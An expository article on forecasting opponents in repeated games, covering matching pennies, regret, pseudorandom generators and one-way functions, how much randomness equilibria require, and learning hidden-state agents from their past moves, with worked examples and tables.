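# Predicting other agents in repeated interaction when their behaviour is computationally hard to forecast

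## What makes another agent's moves hard to forecast?

Agents that meet more than once have a reason to forecast each other's moves. A bidder who knows what a rival will offer tomorrow can bid just above it, and the rival's past bids are the natural basis for a forecast. Game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and computational complexity (the study of how much time and memory a calculation takes) both help explain how well past moves can predict future ones. An agent may follow a short, fixed program and still be unpredictable to any forecaster with a realistic amount of computing time.

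In 1950 Alan Turing described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He was responding to critics who held that, since nobody has found fixed laws of human behaviour, there are none. Turing answered that an observer might fail to discover even a machine's laws within a thousand years. He offered no proof that his program was so hard to predict. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) opens with his remark and shows how to build programs that are this hard to predict, provided that one unproved assumption about computation holds.

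### Games, strategies and scores

In a repeated game, players play the same stage game for many rounds and see each other's past moves. The simplest stage game for studying forecasts is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player's payoff is the reverse. A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's move after every possible history of play. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the available moves, or to whole strategies.

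Suppose the matcher's opponent shows heads with probability p. The matcher then expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2p from showing tails. Unless p is exactly 1/2, one of these is positive, so the matcher can exploit any lean towards one side. The same holds with the roles reversed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, independently in each round. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, point out that a player who follows this equilibrium for n rounds needs n random coin flips. They also work with approximate equilibria, in which a player who deviates may gain, but by no more than a small amount ε per round on average.

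In this game, a matcher who guesses the next move correctly with probability q earns an average of 2q − 1 units per round, so one who is right 55% of the time earns about 100 units over a thousand rounds.

Not every game punishes the player whose moves are easy to read. In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
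|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1. Over many rounds, a player may want the other to predict its moves, for instance that it will respond to defection in one round by defecting in the next.

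The usual definition of equilibrium assumes that players can work out their best moves without effort. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use a bet to show the problem with this assumption. A player sees a large odd number and may say whether it is prime, winning \$2 for a right answer and paying \$1,000 for a wrong one, or may decline and take \$1. Under standard theory, the player should compute the answer and collect \$2, however long the number is. But someone who cannot finish the computation, or for whom the effort outweighs the extra dollar, should take the \$1 unless a guess is more than 99.9% certain to be right. Halpern and Pass rebuild the theory with machines as players, whose payoffs depend on the running time or other complexity of their programs as well as on the moves. Some familiar results then fail. For example, rock-paper-scissors may have no equilibrium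 if randomising lowers a player's payoff more than playing a fixed move does.

Payoffs alone do not tell whether a player did well, because a hard opponent keeps everybody's payoff low. Learning theory uses a relative measure, regret: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single move in hindsight, with the opponent's moves held as they were. If the learner plays aₜ in round t, the opponent plays bₜ, and ℓ is the loss (the payoff with its sign reversed), then after T rounds

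Regret(T) = Σₜ ℓ(aₜ, bₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓ(a, bₜ).

Take a matcher over five rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's move | H | H | T | H | H | |
| Learner's move | H | T | T | T | H | |
| Learner's loss | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Loss of always heads | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Loss of always tails | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

The learner came out one unit ahead, but always showing heads would have brought three, so the regret is −1 − (−3) = 2. Low regret is a weaker achievement than good forecasting. If the opponent strictly alternates heads and tails, a matcher who always shows heads has zero regret after any even number of rounds, even though following the pattern would have won every round. The formula also leaves out the opponent's reactions, because it scores "always heads" against the moves the opponent actually made, which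 might have been different against a player who always showed heads.

### Four sources of unpredictability

A matcher who has watched a thousand rounds may still guess right only half the time. This could have several different causes, and what would help, if anything, depends on the cause.

An opponent's moves may be hard to forecast because they are random. If the opponent flips a fair coin to choose each move, past flips carry no information about the next one, and neither a faster computer nor a full copy of the opponent's program improves the guess. An observer can still forecast the probabilities correctly. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance of heads, and an observer who sees enough flips will arrive at it.

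Alternatively, the opponent may have flipped a coin a few dozen or a few hundred times before the game, kept the results secret, and used this short random string, called the seed, to compute every move. Once the seed is fixed, nothing about the play is random. A forecaster with unlimited time could try every possible seed, discard those that disagree with the moves so far, and use the remaining seeds to predict the next move. But real forecasters don't have enough time. A 128-bit seed has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tested a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

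Some behaviour cannot be forecast even with unlimited time, because no program can compute it. For example, an opponent could number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, then show heads in round k if program k eventually stops and tails if it runs for ever. This rule determines every move, but Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it stops. A forecaster could in principle predict any finite number of rounds, such as the first thousand, from a stored table of moves, but no program can predict every round. No actual computer could play this strategy either. Such strategies arise in the theory of idealised agents, where perfect reasoning about another perfect reasoner can require a strategy that no program computes.

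Finally, the behaviour may depend on the forecast. An opponent who learns the forecaster's guess before moving, and then does the opposite, makes every definite guess wrong. This holds even if the opponent's rule is simple and public and the forecaster has unlimited computing power. If the forecaster is deterministic, an opponent with a copy of its program can learn the guess by running the copy on the same history. The difficulty comes from the feedback loop between prediction and play, so a solution has to change that loop, for example by making the guess random.

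These sources mix in practice. A seed is only as unpredictable as the coin flips that produced it, and an agent that plays from a seed may also react to what others expect of it. But the hidden seed is the case in which the difficulty of forecasting comes entirely from the forecaster's limited computation, and cryptography has defined this case precisely.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

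Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size n, such as n² or n⁵. They call a probability negligible if, for every fixed c, it falls below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough, as 1/2ⁿ does. A chance of 1 in n³ is too large to be negligible, because an efficient forecaster could repeat the attempt until it worked.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. More exactly, an efficient program computes f(x) from x, while for every efficient algorithm A, with x drawn at random from all strings of n bits,

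Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/nᶜ for every c > 0 and all sufficiently large n.

The algorithm succeeds if it finds any input with the same output as x. Multiplying two large primes is the classic candidate for a one-way function, because a computer can do it quickly but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic program G that stretches a random seed s into a longer sequence y₁, …, yₙ which no efficient forecaster can continue noticeably better than by guessing. Written out, for every efficient forecaster D, every position i and every c > 0, and for all sufficiently large n,

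Pr[ D(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = yᵢ ] ≤ 1/2 + 1/nᶜ,

where the probability runs over the choice of seed. This is next-bit unpredictability. Read heads for 0 and tails for 1, and it becomes a statement about matching pennies: an efficient matcher who faces such a sequence earns at most a negligible amount per round.

Moves that merely look random can still be easy to forecast. Many older random-number routines compute each number from the last by the rule xⱼ₊₁ = a·xⱼ + b, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. The output looks irregular, but an observer who knows that the modulus is 101 and sees 7, 38, 92 can work out what comes next. The differences are 31 and 54, and the second must equal a times the first, up to a multiple of 101. That gives a = 5 and b = 3, so the next number must be 59. Goldreich and colleagues note that generators of this kind are easy to predict even when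 the observer does not know the modulus.

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved a theorem that Budinich and Fortnow state as follows. An efficient program's output is unpredictable bit by bit if and only if no efficient test can distinguish it from truly random bits. A test distinguishes the two if it answers yes with noticeably different probabilities in the two cases. So if the next bit is always unpredictable, no other efficient test, such as checking for too few long runs of heads, will distinguish the output from random bits either.

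Anyone who can predict some bit of the generator's output better than chance can also distinguish that output from coin flips. The test runs the predictor on the preceding bits and answers yes if the guess is right. It answers yes half the time on coin flips and more often on the generator's output.

The other direction starts from a test T that outputs yes more often on the generator's output than on coin flips, by a margin ε. We can turn a sequence of coin flips into the generator's output by replacing one bit at a time, starting with the first. The probability of a yes rises by ε in total over these n steps, so at some step i it rises by at least ε/n. That step changes only bit i, so a forecaster that has seen the generator's first i − 1 bits can use T to guess the next one. It flips a coin for bit i, fills the rest with more coin flips, and runs T on the result. If T outputs yes, the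 forecaster guesses the coin's value; if no, it guesses the opposite. A short calculation shows that it is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n, which would break next-bit unpredictability if ε were noticeable.

In a repeated game, a player might count heads, look for streaks or train a model on past moves. These are all efficient tests, so the theorem implies that none of them will find anything to exploit against a true pseudorandom generator. An efficient observer who sees only the moves cannot tell whether the opponent is flipping coins or computing its moves.

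### How safe is the assumption?

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, a result that Budinich and Fortnow credit in its general form to Håstad, Impagliazzo, Luby and Levin. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though cryptographers use this long-standing conjecture as a basic building block (*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, 2026). A proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP, by showing that no efficient program can solve some problems whose solutions an efficient program can check.

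No one has proved the reverse implication, and *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) calls such a proof the "holy grail" of the field. It is difficult to prove because P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some instances of a problem are hard, while an agent that draws its seed at random needs nearly all of them to be hard.

The evidence that particular functions are one-way is mostly that they have survived attack. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) reports that nobody has proved that any function in use is one-way. It also reports Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass's result that one-way functions exist if and only if a certain version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute. Kolmogorov complexity concerns telling random strings from strings with some hidden pattern, which is close to the forecaster's problem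 of deciding whether a record of moves has a pattern.

Recent advances by AI systems in mathematics have raised worries about cryptographic security. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Analysts at the brokerage K33, in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), responded that P versus NP remained unsolved and that even a proof of P ≠ NP would not guarantee that any particular cipher is safe. Rumours also spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had a fast method for factoring, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November. Such a method would break the several pseudorandom generators that rely on factoring being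 hard, but it would not by itself show that one-way functions do not exist.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that if one-way functions did not exist, then for every efficient player who uses fewer than n random bits in n rounds of matching pennies, some efficient opponent would win a noticeable amount on average. An agent with a short secret therefore depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which is a reasonable one. The definitions of "efficient" describe what happens as n grows, so they do not guarantee that a given program with a 128-bit seed will remain unpredictable to a given computer. Judging that requires an estimate of how much computation the best known attack needs.

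### Knowing the program but not the seed

A forecaster could hold the opponent's complete program and be no better off. The definition of a pseudorandom generator allows for this because the generator G is a fixed, public program and only its seed is secret. The bound on the forecaster D's success holds for any efficient algorithm, including one with G written into it.

The forecaster also soon has enough information to identify the seed. Each move it sees rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after a little more than 128 moves, typically only one 128-bit seed fits the record. From then on, the record and the program together determine every later move. Bogdanov and Rosen make the same point in machine-learning terms in *Pseudorandom Functions*: a number of examples proportional to the length of the secret is enough, in principle, to learn the rule with high accuracy, but no efficient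 learner can do it. The forecaster can quickly check a suggested seed by running the program and comparing the output with the record, so finding the seed would become easy if P equalled NP.

A forecaster can still predict the program's moves in some cases. A 20-bit seed has only about a million possible values, and an ordinary computer can try them all. A weak generator, such as the routine with the modulus 101, can be predicted from its earlier output. If the seed leaks, the forecaster can compute all the program's future moves. The program may also use the seed for only some of its moves. If it shows heads in every tenth round and uses the generator in the others, a forecaster who has read it will win every tenth round.

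A sequence computed in advance ignores what the other player does, but most strategies respond to the history of play. A forecaster might therefore try to steer the game into situations that reveal the strategy's secret. Pseudorandom functions can prevent this from working. A pseudorandom function is a family of rules F, one for each secret key s, such that anyone with the key can quickly compute the reply F(x) to any input x. Without the key, no efficient observer can distinguish the replies from those of a completely random function, even by choosing each input after seeing the earlier replies. A strategy that uses the history of the game as the input can thus respond to every earlier move without revealing anything that helps an efficient opponent predict the next one. Pseudorandom functions, too, exist if and only if one-way functions do.

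Goldreich and colleagues describe the resulting difficulty as an exam, a harder version of Turing's. The observer asks for as many replies as it has time for, then chooses a new input. It receives two numbers in random order, the true reply to that input and a random one. It cannot pick out the true reply noticeably more often than half the time.

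## Can an agent with a short secret stay unpredictable for a long time?

A player who wants to follow the equilibrium of matching pennies for a million rounds has to flip a million coins. The player could instead flip 256 coins once, keep the results secret and compute a million moves from them. Whether this works depends on how much the opponent can compute and on the game, because in some games a player loses nothing by being predictable.

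### What an unlimited forecaster wins

Budinich and Fortnow begin with a matcher who has unlimited computing time and knows the opponent's program. The opponent has a seed of k random bits, where k is less than the number of rounds, n. In every round, the matcher checks which of the 2ᵏ possible seeds are consistent with the play so far, then plays the move that most of them would produce.

Take a game of four rounds and an opponent with two random bits, whose program turns the four possible seeds into these moves:

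| Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | H | H | T | H |
| 01 | H | T | H | H |
| 10 | T | H | T | T |
| 11 | T | T | H | T |

Half the seeds begin with heads, so the matcher can only guess in round 1 and wins nothing on average. If the opponent shows heads, seeds 00 and 01 remain. They give different moves in round 2, so the matcher has to guess again. After that, only one seed fits the opponent's moves, so the matcher wins rounds 3 and 4. The same happens if the opponent starts with tails. The matcher therefore wins 2 units on average, which is the number of rounds minus the number of random bits.

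No other program would have served the opponent better. Suppose that a fraction p of the remaining seeds, at least half, agree on the next move. The matcher expects to win 2p − 1 in that round. It also learns something about the seed, and the average amount in bits is the entropy of the move,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit if the seeds split evenly and 0 if they all agree. For every p from 1/2 to 1,

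(2p − 1) + h(p) ≥ 1.

An even split gives the matcher average winnings of 0 and 1 bit of information, full agreement gives winnings of 1 and no information, and a three-to-one split gives winnings of 0.5 and about 0.81 bits. On average, winnings and information add up to at least 1 per round, and so to at least n over n rounds. A k-bit seed contains only k bits to learn, so the matcher's average winnings are at least n − k. Against a 128-bit seed, that is at least 872 units in a thousand rounds and 999,872 in a million.

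Counting seeds suits a player who flips all its coins before the game. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the argument to players who randomise during the game, by adding up the entropy of their moves over the rounds. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time has an entropy of about 0.5 bits, so a player who flips it in every round uses about n/2 bits. The theorem then guarantees the matcher an average of 0.5 per round. The matcher can do better here by always showing heads, which earns an average of 0.78.

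The same bound determines how close to equilibrium the players can come. Budinich and Fortnow prove that, for any γ between 0 and 1, the game has a γ-approximate equilibrium (one in which neither player can gain more than γ per round by deviating) if and only if both players have at least (1 − γ)n random bits. For simplicity, they assume both players have the same number of bits.

Fewer bits are not enough. If both players have only (1 − γ′)n bits, where γ′ is larger than γ, each could earn an average of γ′ per round against the other's strategy. Since one player's winnings are the other's losses, at least one of them currently earns 0 or less and would gain at least γ′ by switching. To show that (1 − γ)n bits are enough, let both players flip coins for the first (1 − γ)n rounds. After that, the matcher always shows heads and the opponent alternates between heads and tails, so each wins half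 of the remaining rounds. Either player could exploit the other's pattern and win all γn of these rounds, but this would raise its average payoff by only γ. With 900 bits each for a thousand rounds, for example, neither player can gain more than 0.1 per round. An exact equilibrium (γ = 0) requires both players to have at least n bits.

Players in an endless game need only a finite number of coin flips if they care less about later rounds. If the payoff in each round counts for 99% as much as in the round before, all future rounds together are worth at most 100 units. If the players flip coins for the first 459 rounds and follow fixed patterns from then on, neither can gain more than 1 unit by deviating. In general, Budinich and Fortnow show that n coin flips are enough if n > log(ε(1 − δ)) / log δ, where δ is the discount factor (here 0.99) and ε is the gain that the players are willing to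 overlook.

### Games in which players can afford to be predictable

Matching pennies is an extreme case, and Hubáček and colleagues asked which other games need randomness in every round. Their answer depends on the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In matching pennies the minmax payoff is 0, because an opponent can hold the matcher to 0 by flipping a fair coin but cannot force a lower payoff.

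A repeated game provably needs randomness throughout if every equilibrium of the stage game gives all players exactly their minmax payoffs. In such a game, if a player needs at least β bits for any equilibrium of a single round, it needs at least βn bits for any equilibrium of n rounds. Every two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, meets the condition on payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium gives each of the three moves a probability of one third. Choosing a move this way takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a thousand rounds take about 1,585 bits per player.

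The proof uses the last round in which the players depart from an equilibrium of the stage game. By definition, some player could do better in that round by changing its move. In all later rounds, that player can play a strategy that guarantees its minmax payoff, which is all it would have received anyway. The player therefore gains by deviating, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium of the repeated game.

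In other games, a single coin flip per player is enough for any number of rounds. Hubáček and colleagues give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Heads | Tails | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| **Heads** | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Tails** | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| **Punish** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

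The middle of the table is matching pennies, and the stage game has no equilibrium in fixed moves. In the repeated game, however, both players can cooperate in every round except the last, when each flips a coin between heads and tails. If one of them deviates earlier, the other plays "punish" until the end. The deviating player earns 6 instead of 3 once, a gain of 3. It then gets at most −3 in the last round instead of an expected 0, which cancels the gain, and it loses 6 in every other remaining round. So neither player gains by deviating, even though both know exactly what the other will do in all but the last round.

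The two kinds of game differ in whether players can deter each other from deviating by threatening a lower payoff. In this example, the coin-flipping equilibrium of the last round gives each player 0 and the minmax payoff is −3, so each player can threaten to lower the other's payoff. Hubáček and colleagues prove that a constant number of random bits is enough if, for each player, some equilibrium of the stage game gives that player more than its minmax payoff, and the available payoffs meet a mild condition. The players follow a fixed schedule for almost the whole game, then play a bounded number of rounds whose payoffs a deviator would forfeit. In a zero-sum game, no equilibrium gives a player more than its minmax payoff, so such threats don't work and each player has to protect itself by being unpredictable.

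A threat may not be credible, though. In the example, the punisher loses 3 units a round by carrying out the punishment, and might prefer not to when the time comes. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response after every possible history, including those nobody expects. A constant amount of randomness can still be enough if the stage game has two equilibria with different payoffs for each player.

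An opponent may also be unable to exploit a player who lacks randomness, even in a game where every equilibrium requires it. Hubáček and colleagues describe another extension of matching pennies in which each player needs at least n random bits in any equilibrium. But the column player can repeat one move for ever that gives the row player 0 whatever the row player does, so the row player cannot profit from knowing the move in advance.

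Hubáček and colleagues left open exactly which games allow equilibria with little randomness. Arthaud (2023) settled the question in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness*. Either the repeated game has an equilibrium in which all players use a constant amount of randomness, or in every equilibrium at least one player needs an amount proportional to n, so no game requires an intermediate amount such as √n bits.

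Arthaud's criterion uses a second version of the minmax payoff, the pure minmax, which is the lowest payoff that opponents can force on a player if they may use only fixed moves. A two-player game has a constant-randomness equilibrium if and only if at least one of the following holds:

- The stage game has an equilibrium in fixed moves, as the prisoner's dilemma does with mutual defection.
- Some schedule of fixed moves gives both players, on average, at least their pure minmax, and some equilibrium of the stage game gives at least one player more than its ordinary minmax.

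Matching pennies meets neither condition. A player can always beat a fixed move, so the pure minmax is 1 for each player. No schedule can give both players an average of 1, because their payoffs add up to 0. In the game with the "punish" move, the pure minmax is −3, cooperation gives each player 3, and the coin-flipping equilibrium gives each 0, so the second condition holds.

The gap between constant and proportional amounts of randomness comes from the limits on punishing with few random bits. If punishers use only √n random bits over n rounds, their moves must be nearly fixed in most rounds. The punished player can respond to these moves and earn close to its pure minmax on average, with a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Any equilibrium with this little randomness must therefore give every player about its pure minmax or more, since a player who got less would gain by deviating.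 Arthaud shows that payoffs of this size, together with an equilibrium that gives some player more than its minmax, are enough to build an equilibrium with constant randomness. This count includes the random bits needed to punish a deviator, whereas Hubáček and colleagues had counted only those used when everyone keeps to the plan.

### What changes when forecasters must be efficient

So far we have assumed that the forecaster can go through every seed. Budinich and Fortnow point out that even finding the majority move among the seeds that fit the record means solving counting problems that probably have no efficient solution, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true.

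The result for matching pennies changes if all players must run in polynomial time. Suppose each player has only nᵟ random bits for n rounds, where δ can be any positive number. With δ = 1/2, for example, a player would have a thousand bits for a million rounds. Budinich and Fortnow prove that such players can reach approximate equilibria if and only if one-way functions exist. In these equilibria, a player could gain less than 1/nᵏ by changing strategy, for any chosen k once n is large enough. Budinich and Fortnow also show that, under further assumptions, a player with more running time than its opponent needs only a number of bits proportional to log n.

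Suppose first that one-way functions exist. Both players can then compute their moves with a pseudorandom generator. No efficient strategy earns more than a negligible amount per round against such a sequence, so both players earn about 0 and neither can gain noticeably by switching to another efficient strategy.

By contrast, a forecaster that is right with probability 1/2 + ε earns an average of 2ε per round, so even a slight edge adds up over a long game. Luck can obscure the edge at first, because chance typically moves the total over n rounds by about √n units. Over a million rounds that is about 1,000 units, the same amount a forecaster earns on average by being right 50.05% of the time. A much smaller edge would be hard to notice in a game of that length.

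If one-way functions do not exist, neither do pseudorandom generators, so by Yao's theorem some efficient forecaster predicts a player with a short seed noticeably better than chance. In any proposed equilibrium, at least one player earns 0 or less and would gain by using such a forecaster against the other. Budinich and Fortnow count a gain of 2ε in every round, but the failure of next-bit unpredictability guarantees an edge in only one round. In the proof by Hubáček and colleagues, the exploiting player therefore plays at random until the forecaster can make a prediction, plays the best response to that prediction, and then returns to random play. Averaging the gain from that one round over the whole game divides it by n, but it is still at least 1/nᶜ for some fixed c, which counts as noticeable.

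A 1990 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggests how such a forecaster could work. As *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states it, one-way functions fail to exist if and only if "universal extrapolation" is possible. Universal extrapolation means that, for any efficient program with random input, an efficient algorithm can take the program's output and draw, almost uniformly at random, one of the inputs that produce it. The theorem guarantees this for infinitely many input lengths, though not necessarily for all. A forecaster with this ability could draw a seed that fits the record of moves, then use it to run the opponent's program one round further. If a fraction p of the fitting seeds lead to one move and the rest to the other, the forecaster is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is above one half unless the seeds split evenly. This method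 depends on one-way functions not existing, an assumption that *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls "seemingly implausible".

Hubáček and colleagues extend the exploitation result to all two-player zero-sum games in which no single move is always at least as good as every other. They treat the seed as a hidden state and apply a method from Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* (2006) for learning such states. However, the guaranteed average profit shrinks as the game gets longer, whereas a forecaster with unlimited computing power wins almost every round against a short seed. They left open whether an efficient forecaster could win a constant amount per round if one-way functions don't exist, even in matching pennies.

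Menuhin and Naor (2025) find the same divide between unlimited and efficient forecasters in a card game, in *Shuffling Cards When You Are of Very Little Brain*. A dealer draws cards one at a time from a deck of n different cards, and a guesser who remembers all earlier draws tries to name the next one. If the dealer shuffles properly, the guesser expects 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1 correct guesses, which is about 4.5 for a deck of 52 and about 14 for a deck of a million. In their version, the dealer can flip new coins at every turn but can store only m bits. They prove that an unlimited guesser can then get on the order of n/m + log m cards right, and they construct a dealer who limits every guesser to that order. With a million cards and a thousand bits of memory, this is on the order of a thousand correct guesses. But if one-way functions exist, the dealer can store a short key to a pseudorandom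 function and hold every efficient guesser to about 14. The key must stay secret, because a guesser who can read the dealer's memory can guess the most likely card efficiently.

These guarantees also depend on moderate stakes. A round of matching pennies is worth at most 1 unit, so a negligible chance of outguessing the generator brings a negligible profit. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) describes a game where this does not hold. One player uses cryptography to commit to a hidden string of bits, and the other guesses it and receives a payoff that doubles with every correct bit. With 100 bits, random guessing earns 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, on average, but a fully correct guess earns 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking the cryptography would then be worth about three times as much as random guessing. Choosing the bits at random may therefore no longer be an equilibrium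 for efficient players by the usual definition. *Pseudo-Equilibria* proposes judging strategies by their average payoff over a realistic number of plays instead, since such a rare gain would almost never occur in that many plays.

### Two ways to use a short secret

A linear feedback shift register stretches a short seed into a long sequence. At each step, a 20-bit register outputs the bit at one end, shifts the others along by one place, and fills the gap with the sum of the bits at certain positions, called taps, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. With well-chosen taps, the sequence repeats only after 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 steps, so it could supply a player's moves for a million rounds of matching pennies. Heads and tails occur almost equally often over a full cycle, so an opponent who only counts heads would find nothing to exploit.

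The weakness is that each new bit is a sum of earlier ones. A three-bit register is small enough to solve by hand. Its output obeys the rule

sₜ = a·sₜ₋₁ + b·sₜ₋₂ + c·sₜ₋₃,

where a, b and c are each 0 or 1 and the forecaster does not know them. Suppose that the first six outputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The fourth output gives 1 = c. The fifth gives 1 = a, and the sixth gives 1 = a + b, so b = 0. The next output must therefore be 1 + 0 + 1 = 0, and the forecaster can compute every later one in the same way.

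The first 40 outputs of a 20-bit register give 20 equations for its 20 unknown taps. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm takes a few hundred simple steps to find a register that fits these outputs, and the forecaster wins every round from round 41 on. A forecaster that already knows the taps needs only the first 20 outputs, because they are the seed.

A longer seed hardly helps. A predictor could also defeat a 20-bit register by trying all million or so seeds, and a 256-bit register has far too many seeds for that. But the same algorithm solves the 256-bit register after 512 outputs, or after 256 if the taps are public.

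A cryptographic generator can expand a seed of the same length into a long stream of bits that should look random to anyone without the seed. ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, does this with a 256-bit key. A million moves at one bit each need 125,000 bytes of the stream, which an ordinary computer generates in a fraction of a second. There are far too many keys to try, and nobody has published a practical way to predict the stream without the key. Cryptographers therefore believe it would stay unpredictable for a million rounds, although no one has proved it.

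The table compares what a matcher would win on average over a million rounds if it knows the opponent's program but not its coin flips or its seed:

| How the opponent chooses its moves | Random bits used | Winnings with unlimited computation | Winnings with the best known practical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coin flip in each round | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 20-bit shift register | 20 | 999,980 | 999,980 |
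| 256-bit shift register | 256 | 999,744 | 999,744 |
| Cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 | at least 999,744 | about 0 |

The last two players have secrets of the same length. The one using the shift register becomes predictable after at most 256 rounds, but the one using the cryptographic generator stays unpredictable for the whole game unless someone finds an efficient way to break the generator.

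## When can an observer learn to forecast an agent from its past moves?

Most agents combine habits, private information and new randomness, and change their behaviour as a game goes on, rather than computing every move with a cryptographic generator. An observer forecasting such an agent needs to know how long to watch it and whether the forecast takes a realistic amount of computation. In *Learning to Impersonate*, Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum studied these questions through a problem from cryptography.

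### Imitating Bob

Alice and Bob share a secret key, which Alice uses to check that messages come from Bob. Eve reads all the messages but doesn't have the key. She wants to send a message that Alice will take for one of Bob's, and she can do this without finding the key if she can forecast Bob's next message about as well as Alice can.

Naor and Rothblum describe Bob as an adaptively changing distribution, a process with a hidden state that changes each round and determines the distribution of the next output. It works as follows:

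1. A generating program draws a hidden initial state of s bits, the secret that Alice and Bob share.
2. In each round, a sampling program takes the hidden state, the public record and some new coin flips. It produces Bob's next move and a new hidden state.
3. Eve sees the move, but not the hidden state or the coin flips. She can watch another round or stop.
4. When Eve stops, she states a probability for each of Bob's possible next moves. This is the prediction round.

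Eve knows both programs. The hidden state can grow without limit, so a move may depend on everything that has happened so far, including what Alice did.

The model compares Eve's forecast with Alice's. Alice knows the initial secret and the public record, but not the results of Bob's coin flips since then. Comparing Eve with someone who knew those results would be unfair, because Bob could flip a coin today and reveal the result tomorrow, and nobody else could forecast that move.

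The gap between two forecasts is their statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each move. If the only moves are heads and tails, this is the difference between the two probabilities of heads. Eve succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, her forecast is within ε of Alice's. For example, if ε = 0.1 and Alice's forecast gives heads a probability of 70%, Eve's must give it between 60% and 80%.

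By this standard, a player who flips a fair coin every round is easy to forecast, because Eve is penalised only for not knowing the secret.

### A secret of s bits can cause only s bits of surprise

Suppose first that Eve has unlimited computing time. She can give every possible secret a weight, starting with equal weights if all secrets are equally likely. After each move, she multiplies each secret's weight by the probability of that move under that secret, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Her forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts that the secrets imply.

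Take a Bob with a one-bit secret. Under secret A he shows heads with probability 0.9 in every round, and under secret B with probability 0.1. The true secret is A, and the first three moves are heads. An event of probability p causes log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin flip causes 1 bit. The last column shows how much more the move surprises Eve than Alice:

| Round | Eve's weight on secret A | Eve's forecast of heads | Alice's forecast of heads | Eve's extra surprise, in bits |
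|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The extra surprise adds up to just under 1 bit and can never exceed 1 bit, however long the game lasts. If Bob shows tails, Eve's extra surprise in that round is negative, because she thought tails was more likely than Alice did.

The limit follows from the way Eve mixes the forecasts. Let P(x) be the probability that the true secret gives to a whole sequence of moves x, and let M(x) be the probability that Eve's mixture gives to it. The true secret is one of 2ˢ secrets in the mixture, so M(x) is at least P(x)/2ˢ, and therefore

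log₂ [P(x)/M(x)] ≤ s.

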